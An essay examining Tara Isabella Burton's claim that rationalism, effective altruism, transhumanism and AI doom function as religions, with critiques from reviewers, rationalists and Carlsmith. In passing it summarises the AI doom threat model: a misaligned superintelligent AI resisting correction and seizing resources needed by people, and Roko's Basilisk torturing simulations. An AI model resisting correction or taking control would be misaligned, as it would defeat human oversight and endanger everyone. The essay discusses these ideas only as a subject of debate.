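# Tara Isabella Burton on rationalists, AI doom and the religiosity of tech culture

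## Who is Tara Isabella Burton, and what does she count as a religion?

Tara Isabella Burton is an American novelist, journalist and theologian who writes about the spiritual lives of people outside organised religion. She often writes about the intellectual culture of Silicon Valley, where people in several overlapping movements hope to reason better, do good more efficiently, escape the limits of the human body and survive the arrival of powerful artificial intelligence. Burton sees these movements as forms of religion. Many of their members are atheists, so her view depends largely on how she defines religion.

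The rationalists are a community that grew up from the late 2000s around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and later Slate Star Codex. They study how human judgement goes wrong and try to correct for it, often by putting numerical probabilities on their beliefs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, wrote much of its early material, partly because he thought human survival depended on clear thinking about AI.

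Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members are also rationalists. At first, they focused mostly on global poverty and gave money for things like malaria nets. Many later turned to risks that threaten all of humanity, including AI.

Transhumanism is older than either. Transhumanists believe that people should use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. Some put their hopes in cryonics (freezing the dead so that future medicine might revive them) or in copying the mind into a computer.

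AI doom is the belief that advanced AI may well kill or permanently disempower humanity. The usual argument is that a system far more capable than people, whose goals its makers got wrong, would have reason to resist correction and take control of resources that people need. People who hold this belief put the likelihood anywhere from a modest chance to near certainty.

### A theologian among the journalists

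Burton studied at Oxford, where she received a doctorate in theology in 2017. In *An Interview with Tara Isabella Burton*, in The Republic of Letters, she describes her thesis as a study of artistic creation in French novels about dandies, men who treated their own personas as works of art. Vox hired her in 2017 as its first religion reporter. In December 2018 she became a columnist at Religion News Service, covering millennials and the religiously unaffiliated. "Strange Rites", her book on new American religions, came out in June 2020, and "Self-Made", a history of self-creation, in 2023. She has also published three novels. According to Guildhall's biographical page, *Tara Isabella Burton*, she is now a lecturer and visiting research fellow at the Catholic University of America, and Forum will publish her history of magic and modernity in 2027. Burton jokes that the three nonfiction books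 are a trilogy about the theology that modern people share without noticing.

Burton writes as a Christian. In a 2020 podcast interview for Hope in Source, *Very Online (Strange Rites)*, she recalled growing up in an Episcopalian family that went to church mainly at Christmas and Easter, and being involved in witchcraft for a time. She thought she could easily have ended up with no religion. By the time the book appeared, she was attending a church that she described to Walker (2020), in *Welcome to intuitional religion*, as "quite Anglo-Catholic". She is on the political left and calls herself a queer-affirming Christian.

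Little of this is obvious in "Strange Rites", where she mostly writes as a neutral guide, but it shows in what she objects to. When a podcast host quoted "we are as gods", the motto of the 1960s counterculture handbook the Whole Earth Catalog, Burton answered that such talk makes her hackles rise, and pointed to Genesis. In The Creative Process interview *Spirituality & Selfhood*, she complained of people who value a religion because it "works for you" without caring whether it is true.

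Burton also told Hope in Source that the objective, rational observer is "a pleasant fiction", however many cognitive biases a person learns to correct. She was talking about liberal politics, but the objection applies directly to the rationalists, whose founding project is correcting biases. She argued from theology that if God became one particular man, then knowledge too belongs to particular bodies in particular communities. Her disagreement with the rationalists is therefore partly about what human beings are, and a reader who doesn't share her view of the Incarnation may want other grounds for her objection.

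### What a religion does

In "Strange Rites" Burton focuses "primarily on what a religion does", as quoted in The Spectator's review, and sets aside where religious belief comes from. In her view, a religion meets four human needs: meaning, purpose, community and ritual. Scholars call this a functional definition. A substantive definition is instead based on what members believe in, usually a god or some other supernatural power.

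Wolfe (2020), in *The Sins and Virtues of New Religions*, explains the four terms, none of which requires a god. Meaning is an account of what life is fundamentally about and what separates good from evil. Purpose is a person's part in that account. Community is the people one relies on, and ritual is how they mark time together, in mourning, celebration, penitence or coming of age.

*The rite stuff*, Stefan Beck's review of the book in the Washington Examiner, traces the definition to the sociologists Émile Durkheim and Peter Berger and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. Durkheim, the most important of the three, looked at what a religious group does together, and Burton borrows his phrase "collective effervescence" for the shared intoxication of people who perform a symbolic act as one body. But Durkheim defined religion by sacred things, which are set apart and forbidden. Berger also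 defined it by the sacred, and argued against defining it by function alone. Burton's list of four leaves out the sacred, which makes her definition much easier to meet.

Her treatment of SoulCycle, a chain of group cycling studios, illustrates the test. She took the classes and wrote about them in *SoulCycle, capitalism and the selling of self-care*, a column that Religion News Service ran on 21 February 2019. She did not sort her observations under the four headings, but they fit them fairly easily.

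For meaning, the instructors teach that most people give too much of themselves to others and that the good life lies in self-actualisation. Burton also finds an underlying creed of consumer capitalism. The rider's purpose is to push past her limits, remake her body and return with new energy to work, where she can earn the money for another $36 class. Community comes from two neon signs, one calling riders a tribe, a crew, a cult and a soul, and the other warning them that their energy affects their neighbours. For ritual, an instructor pedals on a raised podium among lit candles and leads the room through movements that Burton describes as "a cross between pushups and prostrations".

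SoulCycle's cycling classes have all four elements, so they count as a religion, and Burton calls SoulCycle "as fully structured as a religion". But as a Christian she thinks it a poor one, and her objection is the old charge of idolatry. Medieval Catholics in hair shirts also made the body suffer, she writes, but they wanted communion with a higher power, whereas at SoulCycle "the body is worshipper, temple and deity alike".

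The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. The signs and instructors' patter come from a company that sells spin classes as a spiritual experience, so they don't show what the riders believe. Burton's interview for Vox with Casper ter Kuile, a researcher at Harvard Divinity School, provides slightly more direct evidence. In the passage that Gracy Olmstead quotes in The American Conservative's *The Holy Church of CrossFit*, ter Kuile says that people come to lose weight and stay for the relationships. He also compares CrossFit's named workouts, which thousands of people perform all over the world, to congregations saying the Lord's Prayer. Olmstead replies that gyms tend to send the children to daycare, and Wolfe finds that the new faiths in general have little room for children, the old and the severely disabled. If community means the people one relies on, a fitness class probably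 offers less of it than its signs suggest.

### The Remixed and their rival creeds

Burton needs a wide definition of religion because most Americans with no religious affiliation still believe in God or some other higher power. About a quarter of American adults, and nearly 40 per cent of the youngest, tell pollsters that they have no affiliation. Researchers call them the "Nones". In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey that The Spectator's reviewer cites, 17 per cent of the Nones believed in the God of the Bible and another 55 per cent in some other higher power or spiritual force.

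Burton calls people who assemble a spiritual life from several sources the Remixed. Many are Nones, but some are churchgoers. *Among the Nonbelievers*, a review in The Nation, gives the example of someone who attends a Presbyterian service now and then, lights Shabbat candles and meditates with an app. Burton told Hope in Source that about 60 per cent of self-described Christians hold at least one New Age belief, such as astrology or reincarnation.

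In her account, these people share an "intuitional religion", in which authority rests on personal feeling and experience, and outside rules seem oppressive or even evil. She sees American history as a pendulum that swings between this and institutional religion. In the nineteenth century, the intuitional side included Ralph Waldo Emerson and the Transcendentalists, as well as New Thought, a movement that taught the power of positive thinking. Burton expects the present swing toward intuitional religion to last longer, because consumer capitalism and the internet have taught people to expect everything to be tailored to them. She attributes the swing to distrust of institutions rather than narcissism, and argues that trusting one's gut is a fairly rational response when universities, politicians, doctors and the press have all lost the public's trust.

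Rationalists fit this picture awkwardly because they share the suspicion of established authority but distrust gut feeling at least as much. In the book, Burton discusses them under the second of three movements that she thinks are competing to become America's civil religion, the shared creed and rites through which a country understands itself.

The first, social justice culture, locates evil in an unjust society that has warped otherwise good people. Techno-utopianism is her name for the Silicon Valley culture that hopes to perfect human beings through technology. Its followers see biology as the enemy. Patheos' review, *The Old Gods or the New*, lists Yudkowsky's rationality among the ingredients of techno-utopianism, beside Stoicism and Zen. The third movement, "atavism", is a reactionary longing for hierarchy, strength and fixed gender roles. Its followers range from admirers of the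 psychologist Jordan Peterson to the racist alt-right, and they think modern talk of equality hides the truth about nature. Burton calls atavism the most dangerous of the three.

Burton does not name a winner among the three. In his 2020 review for Christianity Today, David Zahl thought social justice was ahead, and observed that the techno-utopians had the fewest adherents but by far the most money, as well as the platforms on which the other two fight. Burton calls all three "pagan ideologies" because they find the sacred within the world and not beyond it. That label relies on the idea of the sacred, which her four-part test leaves out. Micah Meadowcroft disputes the label in Genealogies of Modernity's *Strange Rites in a Spiritual Wilderness*, arguing that the language of all three is still Christian.

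### Is everything a religion, then?

Almost anything people care about enough will supply some meaning, company and habits, and several reviewers ran into this difficulty. The Spectator's reviewer could not tell where Burton draws the line. She seems to require seriousness from a religion in some places but accept fandom in others, even though *Star Trek* fans who speak of their "canon" are half joking. The reviewer also noticed that she leaves out environmentalism, which would surely qualify.

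For a column in Christianity Today, Bonnie Kristian asked Burton by email why she had singled out three new movements when ordinary party politics also has beliefs, rituals, saints and heresies. Burton agreed that it does, and gave the partisan fervour of many white evangelicals as an example. The Nation's reviewer raised a different objection, drawing on William James, the psychologist who wrote "The Varieties of Religious Experience". James thought that religion involves a feeling that is "solemn, serious, and tender". A movement could have all four of Burton's elements without that feeling, and since she quotes few interviews with her subjects, it is hard to know what they feel.

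Burton replies in the book that no single movement has to supply all four elements any more, because a person can find community in a fandom and meaning in activism. That may well be true of people, but it makes the problem worse by moving the test from the movement to the individual. Supplying only one element of somebody's religion does not make a movement a religion.

One can build a stricter test from her remarks. She writes that the social justice movement succeeds because it joins the four elements "in an internally cohesive way". A religion would then have to offer all four, held together by an account of good and evil. A chess club and most gyms would fail this test, but party politics might pass.

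Burton's best answer is the one she gave Hope in Source. Conservatives like to say that social justice activists are a cult, and she wanted such readers to stop and work out what the insult means by asking what these people think is good, where they locate evil, and what need the movement meets. Used this way, calling a movement a religion is only the start of an inquiry. This partly answers Beck, who complained that knowing what makes something a religion does not help anyone to judge it. Burton can reply that the judging comes later, once the movement's first principles are clear.

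This defence limits what the label "religion" can show, most of all for the movements concerned with AI. If "religion" is a way of asking questions, then we learn nothing new about rationalists by calling rationalism a religion, and the label is no evidence against their beliefs. A functional definition is designed to leave aside whether beliefs are true. People could draw meaning, purpose, community and ritual from the prospect of an AI catastrophe and still be right that it is coming.

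## What does she find religious in rationalism, transhumanism and AI doom?

Burton's main first-hand evidence that rationalists behave religiously comes from one evening in December 2018, when she attended a Secular Solstice at a theatre in midtown Manhattan. Raymond Arnold, a rationalist musician, had started this winter ceremony without a god some years earlier. About 100 people came, many of them rationalists or effective altruists. Burton described the night in one of her first columns, *'Hacking the good' from religion at a secular solstice*, for Religion News Service.

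### A night at the Solstice

The celebrants began by turning east, south, west and north, and promised to honour the virtues that tradition links with each direction. They sang, rose to call out "I am here", and listened to a bearded man in a black robe speak about being alive and being together. They put out LED candles one by one while reflecting on death and on living in a world with no built-in meaning. Monty Python's "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life" and a song from the video game Portal served as hymns. In another song, the singer described what different burial methods would do to his body, then ended with a verse about how science might defeat death.

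Many attendees told Burton they wanted to "hack into the good of religion". They wanted fellowship, shared values and hope for a better future, but without a God they saw no good reason to believe in. One person said the group had been strangers before the previous year's Solstice and a community afterwards.

The Solstice fits the four-part definition of religion that Burton later used in "Strange Rites" much better than SoulCycle does. The participants had an account of the world (nobody designed it, and death is an evil), a part to play in it (supporting science, at least with money), a community and a ritual. They also made the ritual themselves, whereas SoulCycle's riders buy theirs from a company. Burton's discussion of the Solstice also includes the sacred, which her later definition leaves out. She cites Mircea Eliade, a historian of religions who thought that religion divides time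 and space into the sacred and the profane.

It is less clear what the Solstice shows about rationalism in general, because its organisers put the religious features there on purpose. Plough's *Simulating Religion* (2018), a Christian outsider's account of the rationalists, quotes Arnold as writing that he had "the hubris" to arrange a carefully designed ritual for himself and his friends. In the version it describes, participants bring lamps and imitation lightsabers, put them all out, sit together in the dark and then light them again as a sign of a brighter future. The designers apparently thought of it as a "reverse Hanukkah". "It may be weird to engineer that, but we're all engineers," said Alex Altair, a software developer who had helped organise some of the events. By 2016 seven cities had a Solstice. About 3,000 people answered the LessWrong survey that year, and Burton doesn't indicate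 how many of them would ever attend one.

Burton gave a darker account of the evening in *Rational Magic* (2023), a long essay in The New Atlantis about people who had become disillusioned with rationalism. There the candles stand for superstitions, and the ceremony builds toward total darkness, which is spoiled when one candle won't go out. The participants meditate on the finality of death and the non-existence of God, and their only hope lies in supporting "quixotic" research into prolonging life. The essay leaves out the songs and the cries of "I am here". Five years earlier, Burton had called the celebration "alternately bleak and optimistic", and the candles had prompted thoughts about death, not superstition. Both accounts may be true, since a candle can stand for several things. But the earlier column is probably the better record, because she wrote it within days of the event, and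 the 2023 essay's focus on what rationalism lacked favours the bleak details.

Neither account mentions AI. The subject may well have come up, because speakers at Solstices often talk about their hopes and fears for the distant future. But Burton's evening can't show that AI doom is central to whatever religious life rationalists may have.

### The swordsman's void

Burton's January 2019 column *If God is dead, is it OK if we save ourselves?* opens with Yudkowsky's short essay *The Twelve Virtues of Rationality*, which she treats as his manifesto. Yudkowsky lists eleven virtues, including curiosity, lightness, empiricism and humility, and then a nameless twelfth, which he also calls "the void". He writes that someone who practises the techniques for many years may "glimpse the center" and see that all techniques are one.

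Burton finds two religious ideas in rationalism: purification and gnostic knowledge, a hidden insight that saves whoever attains it. In her reading, evolution has left people with irrational brains, rationalists purify themselves by removing their biases, and purified people will then build an "earthly kingdom" of maximum mental efficiency. She adds that secular groups, like the Marxists before them, are developing "eschatologies of human self-improvement". An eschatology is a doctrine of how history ends and who survives it.

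She captures Yudkowsky's tone well but doesn't mention its source. Before and after the passage she quotes, he quotes Miyamoto Musashi, a Japanese swordsman whose *Book of Five Rings* dates from 1645 and ends with a book on the Void. Musashi says that a swordsman who parries or touches the enemy's sword must cut the enemy in the same movement. Yudkowsky applies this to thinking. He says that every step of reasoning should cut through to the right answer, and that a person who gets the wrong answer can't excuse it by saying he followed the proper method.

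The void is therefore partly a warning against devotion to technique, including the techniques in Yudkowsky's own list. It still has a religious background, since emptiness is central to Buddhism, but that background is much closer to Zen than to Gnosticism.

"Purification" is a fair word for a discipline of removing biases under "strict constraints". The idea of secret knowledge fits less well, because Yudkowsky put the essay on the open web. In it he tells readers to test their beliefs by observation, argue with other people and take precautions against their own errors. Anyone with better evidence should therefore be able to correct a rationalist, whereas a gnostic's insight isn't open to correction by outsiders. Leah Libresco, whose husband wrote the essay in Plough, was especially struck by Yudkowsky's virtue of lightness, which asks people to let evidence change their minds. She credits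 it with helping her to become a Catholic.

Burton also wrote the column to answer Andrew Sullivan, a conservative commentator. A month earlier, in New York magazine, he had called social justice a new religion and compared its activists to zealots. Burton agrees that it is a kind of religion, with jargon and rituals for policing its members. But she rejects his view that such faiths are substitutes for the Protestantism that once united the country, because she thinks they have moved salvation from God to human beings. She thinks Sullivan was too busy criticising these movements to notice how optimistic they are.

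Burton's evidence supports Sullivan more than she allows. The people at the Solstice had just told her that they wanted religion's benefits without its God, and she had asked how other communities "fill that gap". In a passage of "Strange Rites" quoted in a Gospel Coalition review, she writes of "experientially satiating substitutes" for older moral and metaphysical systems. Burton may still be right that the new faith has a new idea of salvation, even if Sullivan is right that it meets an old need.

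Burton ends the column by saying that traditional notions of human frailty have collapsed. This is an odd thing to say about rationalists, who start from the premise that the mind is unreliable but have given up the belief that people must stay that way.

### Overturning biology

In "Strange Rites" Burton extends the argument from minds to bodies. She writes that techno-utopians think people can overturn or overwrite the "seeming tyranny of biology", and even death. They want to transcend the human condition while staying within the material world, and she calls the result "a kind of earthly divinity". A review in the New York Journal of Books highlights her claim that they see optimisation as the telos, or purpose, of the universe. They dream of a world in which everyone becomes an "optimally efficient" machine.

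The book describes wealthy believers paying for research into cryonics and copying minds onto computers. The Gospel Coalition's reviewer adds parabiosis, an experimental treatment that puts young people's blood into older bodies, and says the investor Peter Thiel has funded it heavily. Burton notes in "Rational Magic" that Thiel also gave more than $1 million to Yudkowsky's research institute.

This part of her case works well for transhumanism. People who sign up for cryonics have a kind of hope about their own deaths that people have usually found in religion, and they have a practice to go with it. Their hope differs from a Christian's mainly because it depends on whether future doctors can repair frozen tissue, which is a biological question.

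The chapter is weaker as a portrait of a single movement. According to Patheos, the creed that Burton calls the "Californian ideology" depends on freedom from regulation, which suits investors like Thiel. But Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* replies to a similar grouping by the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, whose acronym TESCREAL covers transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and four related movements. The article contrasts Yudkowsky with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. The two men share several assumptions, including that human minds aren't unique and that the future will get very strange very soon. Burton could reasonably call that a common creed, but it is a thin one if its believers disagree about whether to build AI.

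### Is AI doom a doctrine of the last things?

Readers can combine points from across Burton's work into an argument that AI doom is an eschatology, but she does not seem to have made that argument directly in any essay or interview.

The argument would begin with the ideas that evolution has made human brains irrational and that a discipline can correct this flaw. Burton states both in the 2019 column. The next idea would be that a few people see what others miss. Burton comes close to this in "Rational Magic", where she writes that rationalism gave people the chance to join a group of "brilliant, committed young heroes" who could save humanity. Altair gave Plough a milder version. He thought people with enough "hardiness of mind" would end up ranking AI among the gravest dangers to humanity.

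The last religious element is the belief that history will end in ruin or deliverance. Burton describes both outcomes in "Rational Magic". Early on, she says Yudkowsky's chief interest was saving the world from a hostile AI that could wipe out humanity. Near the end, she quotes his Harry Potter fan fiction, in which humanity's descendants live among the stars and weep to learn that death ever existed.

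Burton never joins these pieces together. A reader has to infer that the hostile AI serves as a last judgement, in which the discipline and the heroes prove their worth. The argument counts against belief in AI doom only if people accept it because it completes this story, and Burton doesn't claim that they do.

In "Rational Magic", Burton writes that rationalist optimism is giving way to "a kind of techno-apocalypticism". She means the feeling that civilisation has reached its limits and that something newer and weirder has to replace it, although the phrase could be mistaken for a reference to AI doom. She attributes the fear of unfriendly AI to the optimists, listing it beside malaria nets as one of the problems that clever people with the right tools set out to solve.

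Her newsletter, The Lost Word, discusses AI at greater length and in openly religious language. In *on brainworms* she describes chatbots as a way of summoning "egregores", an occultists' term for beings that a shared culture generates and that then take hold of people's minds. She worries about what this does to chatbot users and doesn't mention human extinction. Even when she uses the word "apocalyptically", she means it in its old sense of unveiling, writing that AI reveals how empty most business emails are.

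Others have explicitly compared these ideas to religious beliefs about the end of the world. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), Torres compares the singularity, the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence, to the Rapture. They also compare visions of an AI apocalypse to the final judgement, and cryonics to the resurrection. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, says in the same article that these ideologies are more influential than most of the world's religions. Ruby Thelot, in a 2026 essay for the Social Science Research Council, finds a biblical sequence in stories about AI, in which upheaval is a necessary step toward paradise.

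That sequence suits people who look forward to the singularity much better than people who dread it. In the Book of Revelation, the faithful come through the catastrophe and reach the New Jerusalem. In the usual story of AI doom, everyone dies, rationalists included, and no paradise follows. Believers think human choices will decide whether the catastrophe happens, and they hope for a wonderful future only if it doesn't. The story of Jonah is probably a closer biblical model. He told the people of Nineveh that their city would fall in forty days, but God spared it because they repented.

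Rationalist lore contains one scene of judgement, known as Roko's Basilisk. In 2010 a LessWrong contributor suggested that a future benevolent AI might torture simulated copies of people who had not done enough to bring it into existence. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it because of the distress it could cause. The idea resembles a doctrine of hell, but in the 2016 survey only 10 per cent of respondents said they had ever felt any anxiety about it.

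Even an exact parallel with religion would not refute the forecast of AI doom, because people can assess the reasons for it without knowing anything about rationalist rituals. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", describes the central mechanism. AI systems become better than people at AI research and build systems that are better still at it, and the loop continues until a single system exceeds all of humanity in every mental ability. Researchers can check the early stages by measuring how much AI research the systems do and whether progress speeds up as a result. The last stage is much harder to check, because nobody can safely run the experiment.

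Critics of the forecast can therefore attack it on its evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the AI safety community has no standard argument to respond to and no single unifying text. If they are right that the forecast is unfalsifiable, that is a serious fault whether or not the community holds Solstice rituals. The religious parallel gives sceptics a weaker argument. People may find a story persuasive because it has a familiar shape, so it deserves extra scrutiny.

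### How rationalists answer the charge

Rationalists do not seem to have answered Burton by name, but they have long faced similar charges. Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, called one of his posts "Is Everything a Religion?", a title that echoes the complaint by Burton's reviewers that her definition of religion is too broad. Yudkowsky argued in "Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult" that any group with an unusual goal drifts toward cultishness unless its members keep working against it. He attributed this to human nature, so in his view the drift is not evidence that the goal is bad.

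Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, told Plough that he asks critics who call the community "culty" to be more specific. He thinks small communities built around ideas should worry about conformism and overconfidence, but that weirdness is not a problem in itself. His request is fair, and Burton's evidence does not really meet it. The robes and LED candles she describes are weird, but to show conformism or overconfidence she would need to look at how rationalists treat dissenters and how often their predictions come true.

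Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who is himself worried about AI, concedes much more. In "Deep atheism and AI risk" he argues that a basic mistrust of nature, and of intelligence as such, drives much of the discussion that descends from Yudkowsky. Besides not believing in God, as a shallow atheist does, a deep atheist stops expecting protection from parents, teachers, traditions or the natural world. Yudkowsky, whose parents were Orthodox Jews, has said that losing trust in the sanity of the people around him started his growth as a rationalist. He has also written that the rescuer has no rescuer, no mother and no father, "only nothingness above". He concludes that people have to take responsibility themselves.

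Carlsmith also finds something close to sacred in how rationalists insist on facing the truth, however terrible. Many would refuse a machine that gave them pleasant illusions, even if their charitable goals were already secure. He remembers his first rationalist solstice, just after Donald Trump's election, when the speakers said plainly that things might not be all right and that nobody knew. He was grateful that they offered no comfort they couldn't justify, whereas an eschatology normally promises believers that the end is in good hands.

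His account also suggests how a religious or anti-religious temperament could distort a forecast. The fact that reality could be terrible doesn't show that it probably is, and constant vigilance does harm that a bare possibility of danger can't justify. The probability has to be estimated from evidence. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky confuses the question of whether reality could be terrible with the question of whether it probably is, and often treats people who see less danger as if they had failed to face the truth. Readers who suspect that Yudkowsky's mistrust affected how he read the evidence have good reason to check his estimates, but their suspicion alone doesn't show that the estimates are wrong.

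## Why does she say some rationalists turned to ritual and magic?

Burton thinks some rationalists turned to ritual and magic because rationalism gave them a great cause to work for but too little else to sustain them. She makes this argument in "Rational Magic", a 2023 New Atlantis essay about the postrationalists, a loose online group of writers, readers and Twitter personalities. Many of them had been rationalists or effective altruists. They kept the rationalists' fondness for jargon and forbidden topics, but took up meditation, Tarot cards and religious ritual, which rationalists had usually dismissed as "woo".

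### A vitamin deficiency

A former senior employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which opened in Oxford in 2011, told Burton that his years there were the most exciting of his career. He had expected the movement to work out exactly where money should go, and to find and fix its own mistakes. He lost heart because it focused so much on what it could count, such as the number of students it had steered into approved careers. He said people became less vibrant as they tried to fit into "a slightly soulless bureaucracy of good-doing".

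Tyler Alterman, once the centre's director of growth, compared his experience to a "vitamin deficiency". He had assumed that anyone who wanted to think clearly and save lives had to put personal desires aside. He even screened potential friends for their usefulness as allies against existential risks, or threats to all of humanity. Then depression and a stress-related gut illness left him unable to work for several years. He concluded that he couldn't function without the kinds of creativity he had dismissed as useless. He also came to think that rationalists were neglecting intuition, a powerful way to discover the truth in his view.

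Leah Libresco Sargeant, a Catholic convert who used to work at the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs training workshops in Berkeley, told Burton that rationalists called such cravings "pica", after the compulsion to eat dirt and other things that aren't food, which is often a sign of a poor diet. A rationalist drawn to ritual could therefore take the feeling seriously without believing in anything supernatural, and would ask what need was behind it and whether something better could satisfy that need.

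The comparison with diet is limited because nobody has a test for a shortage of ritual, as doctors do for a shortage of iron. Alterman's story is good evidence that he was missing something, but he mentions friendship and creative work, which people can have without magic.

Burton opens with a young man she calls Vogel, who was longing for meaning before he met any rationalists. Rationalism can't have caused that longing, though it may have failed to satisfy it. He was a pastor's son in Kentucky, schooled at home among evangelicals, and lost his faith as a teenager in what he describes as a vision of God "sacrificed on the altar of truth". He moved to Seattle, worked as a university janitor, ran a rationalist reading group and practised historical swordsmanship with people he describes as "pagan types". Nietzsche finally showed him a way to bring his intellectual and creative lives together.

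### The metatribe

Burton dates the change in rationalist culture to the late 2010s. A large rationalist meetup she attended in 2018 included a talk on Tarot. Leverage Research, a think tank funded by Peter Thiel, hired many rationalists and effective altruists. It was studying how energy healers and mesmerists might influence people through nonverbal cues. Some postrationalists practised Vajrayana Buddhism, and others tried "shadow work", a psychological and spiritual form of self-examination. The ritual artist Rebecca Fox designed custom ceremonies and called them "psychospiritual technology".

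These people found one another through Twitter's recommendations, and pandemic isolation made many of them want company in person. In September 2020 Alterman announced the "dawn of the metatribe", using a term he had heard on a podcast. He said its members were scientific without "scientism", and spiritual without being New Age or traditionally religious. The metatribe included postrationalists and people from other subcultures who had arrived at similar ideas. Burton admits that nobody agrees on who belongs to it.

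Many in the metatribe, whose members met on Twitter, admire John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto. He gave Burton the most developed account of what rationalists lack. He thinks they have reduced reason to computation, whereas ancient thinkers connected it with wisdom, which a person acquires through practice, ritual and imagination. He told her that wisdom also takes a community that will stay with someone for a long time, and that people are most likely to find one in a tradition with a history.

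The timing is less clear-cut than Burton suggests. Rationalists had been holding the Secular Solstice for years by 2018, so some had adopted ritual without leaving rationalism. The postrationalists went further mainly by trusting intuition and taking an interest in the occult.

### Effective altruism and Sam Bankman-Fried

Burton criticizes effective altruism for its effect on its members. She says it asks them to give up "cheap sentiment", including any special attachment to people nearby, and to do as much good as possible for the world at large. In practice, she writes, this usually means making a lot of money in technology or finance and giving it to global health.

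Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the most famous person to follow that plan. Burton mentions his arrest in one sentence, where she calls it a major public relations hit for the movement, and draws no lesson from it. He had not yet stood trial when she wrote. In November 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

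Other critics gave the Bankman-Fried case much more weight than Burton does. Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, counted two "mighty takedowns" of the movement after the sentencing. In one of them, a Wired article, the philosopher Leif Wenar proposed putting Bankman-Fried's "ruinous philosophy" on trial too. Burton's criticism doesn't depend on the fraud at FTX.

The best evidence for this is Alterman's own account. In *Effective altruism in the garden of ends* (2022), he describes going from being the happiest person he knew to wanting to end his life. He had read an article that put the cost of saving a child at about $800. He reckoned that he could raise that much in the time it took to watch a film, and concluded that watching one made him a murderer. He began working 12 to 14 hours a day, including weekends, and gave up art, live music, phone calls to his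 mother and the hope of becoming a father.

When he began to tire, he allowed himself some pleasures again, but only to restore his energy. He went for walks to improve his brain chemistry, and in the back of his mind he kept wanting them to refresh him faster. He recovered after he realised that his sense of obligation had come from his own wish to see other people flourish. He could then treat that wish as one of the things he wanted for their own sake, along with love and dancing.

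Alterman thinks his experience is common among especially devoted effective altruists, and several people who commented on the essay recognised themselves in it. Another commenter had never found the movement so severe. He had pledged a tenth of his income and never thought he should give more. Even the $800 article's author had warned Alterman that nobody can be fully effective all the time "without going crazy".

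In a 2024 essay, also for The New Atlantis, Ari Schulman blames this misery on the movement's ideas rather than on the temperament of the people who take them furthest. He starts from the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that a child dying far away has the same claim on us as a child drowning in front of us. Schulman says that someone who accepts this has no reason within the theory to stop giving. Most people do stop, but they rely on moral ideas from outside the theory to do so.

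Effective altruists can reply that exhausted people do less good, so by their own theory they should rest. But Alterman tried resting for that reason, and it didn't work. Schulman is probably right that the theory sets no comfortable limit, but this doesn't show that most members suffer as a result.

Schulman also overstates Burton's evidence. He writes that she described several people whom the ideology had brought to "soul-breaking despair", but only Alterman's account in her essay comes close to that. The unnamed employee was disillusioned, and Vogel says he was very depressed when he read Nietzsche but doesn't blame rationalism.

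Neither essay shows that the charity fails. Schulman himself cites an estimate by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, that the donations it has directed have saved about 215,000 lives, and he says people should celebrate this. Burton asks how anyone can promote the good life for others without being sure what it is. The answer is fairly easy for malaria nets, because a donor doesn't need a theory of the good life to know that a child is better off without malaria. Her question is much harder for people who want to shape the distant future.

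### Does it matter whether the magic is real?

Burton concludes that the postrationalists value religion for what it does for them and treat its truth as irrelevant or obsolete. They might cast a love spell, go to church, join an ecstatic dance class or take psychedelic mushrooms, all to get the same sense of meaning. Sargeant says they approach religion as if it were a recreational drug. Sarah Perry, who wrote for the postrationalist blog Ribbonfarm, hopes to identify the "micronutrients" in ritual and supply them in other ways.

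Some postrationalists have defended this attitude openly. An anonymous critique, *Why I'm Not A Postrat* (2021), quotes the writer Sonya Mann, who argues that people should believe facts only where they will act on them and being wrong would hurt them. On every other subject, she says, they should believe whatever is most advantageous. *Why I'm Not A Postrat* answers that people who avoid unwelcome facts often hurt others as well, such as a newborn who depends on their decisions about work and money.

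Burton's position here is slightly awkward, since she defined religion in "Strange Rites" by what it does. But she used that definition to study other people's religions, and a scholar can set aside whether a prayer reaches anyone more easily than the person praying can.

Her conclusion fits some of her subjects better than others. David Chapman, whose website Meaningness is one of the postrationalists' main texts, writes that meaning is neither objective nor subjective and is not a human invention. Burton quotes this and then concludes that, in practice, the details of meaning are "up to us to decide", which is close to the position Chapman rejects. In a dialogue with Worley in *What is "Meaningness"*, another reader takes Chapman to be saying that existentialism, which tells people to create their own meaning, is false.

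Gordon Seidoh Worley, who says he gave the postrationalists their name, is a harder case. In *Postrationality, An Oral History*, the edited transcript of a talk, he recommends Zen partly for its results, and says his average day has gone from three or four out of ten to nine. But he also practises within a tradition, wants teachers to have their own teachers' approval, and regards the lack of separation between self and other as a genuine insight.

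Alterman fits the conclusion least well. He became ill when he valued everything for its usefulness and got better when he stopped. He would presumably agree with Burton that a person who prays or dances only for the benefits has missed the point.

### Human godliness

Burton also concludes that rationalists and postrationalists share a faith in "human godliness", by which she means that people create the world as well as receive it. The rationalists dreamed of abolishing bias and death, and the postrationalists dream of healing the divided self or feeling at one with everything. She thinks both groups want to become more than human. This would explain why some postrationalists like chaos magick, an occult practice in which it is hard to tell the power of persuasion from the supernatural.

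Burton's evidence about the rationalists comes from "Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality", Yudkowsky's fan fiction of nearly 700,000 words, which brought many readers into the movement. In it, Harry "wants to discover the laws of magic and become a god", and Burton writes that his rationality gives him godlike powers to understand and shape his world. For the postrationalists, she cites Vogel, who told her that Nietzsche, the occult and modern rationality all contain an implicit desire to become a god. When she asked whether he wanted to be one, he declined to answer on the record.

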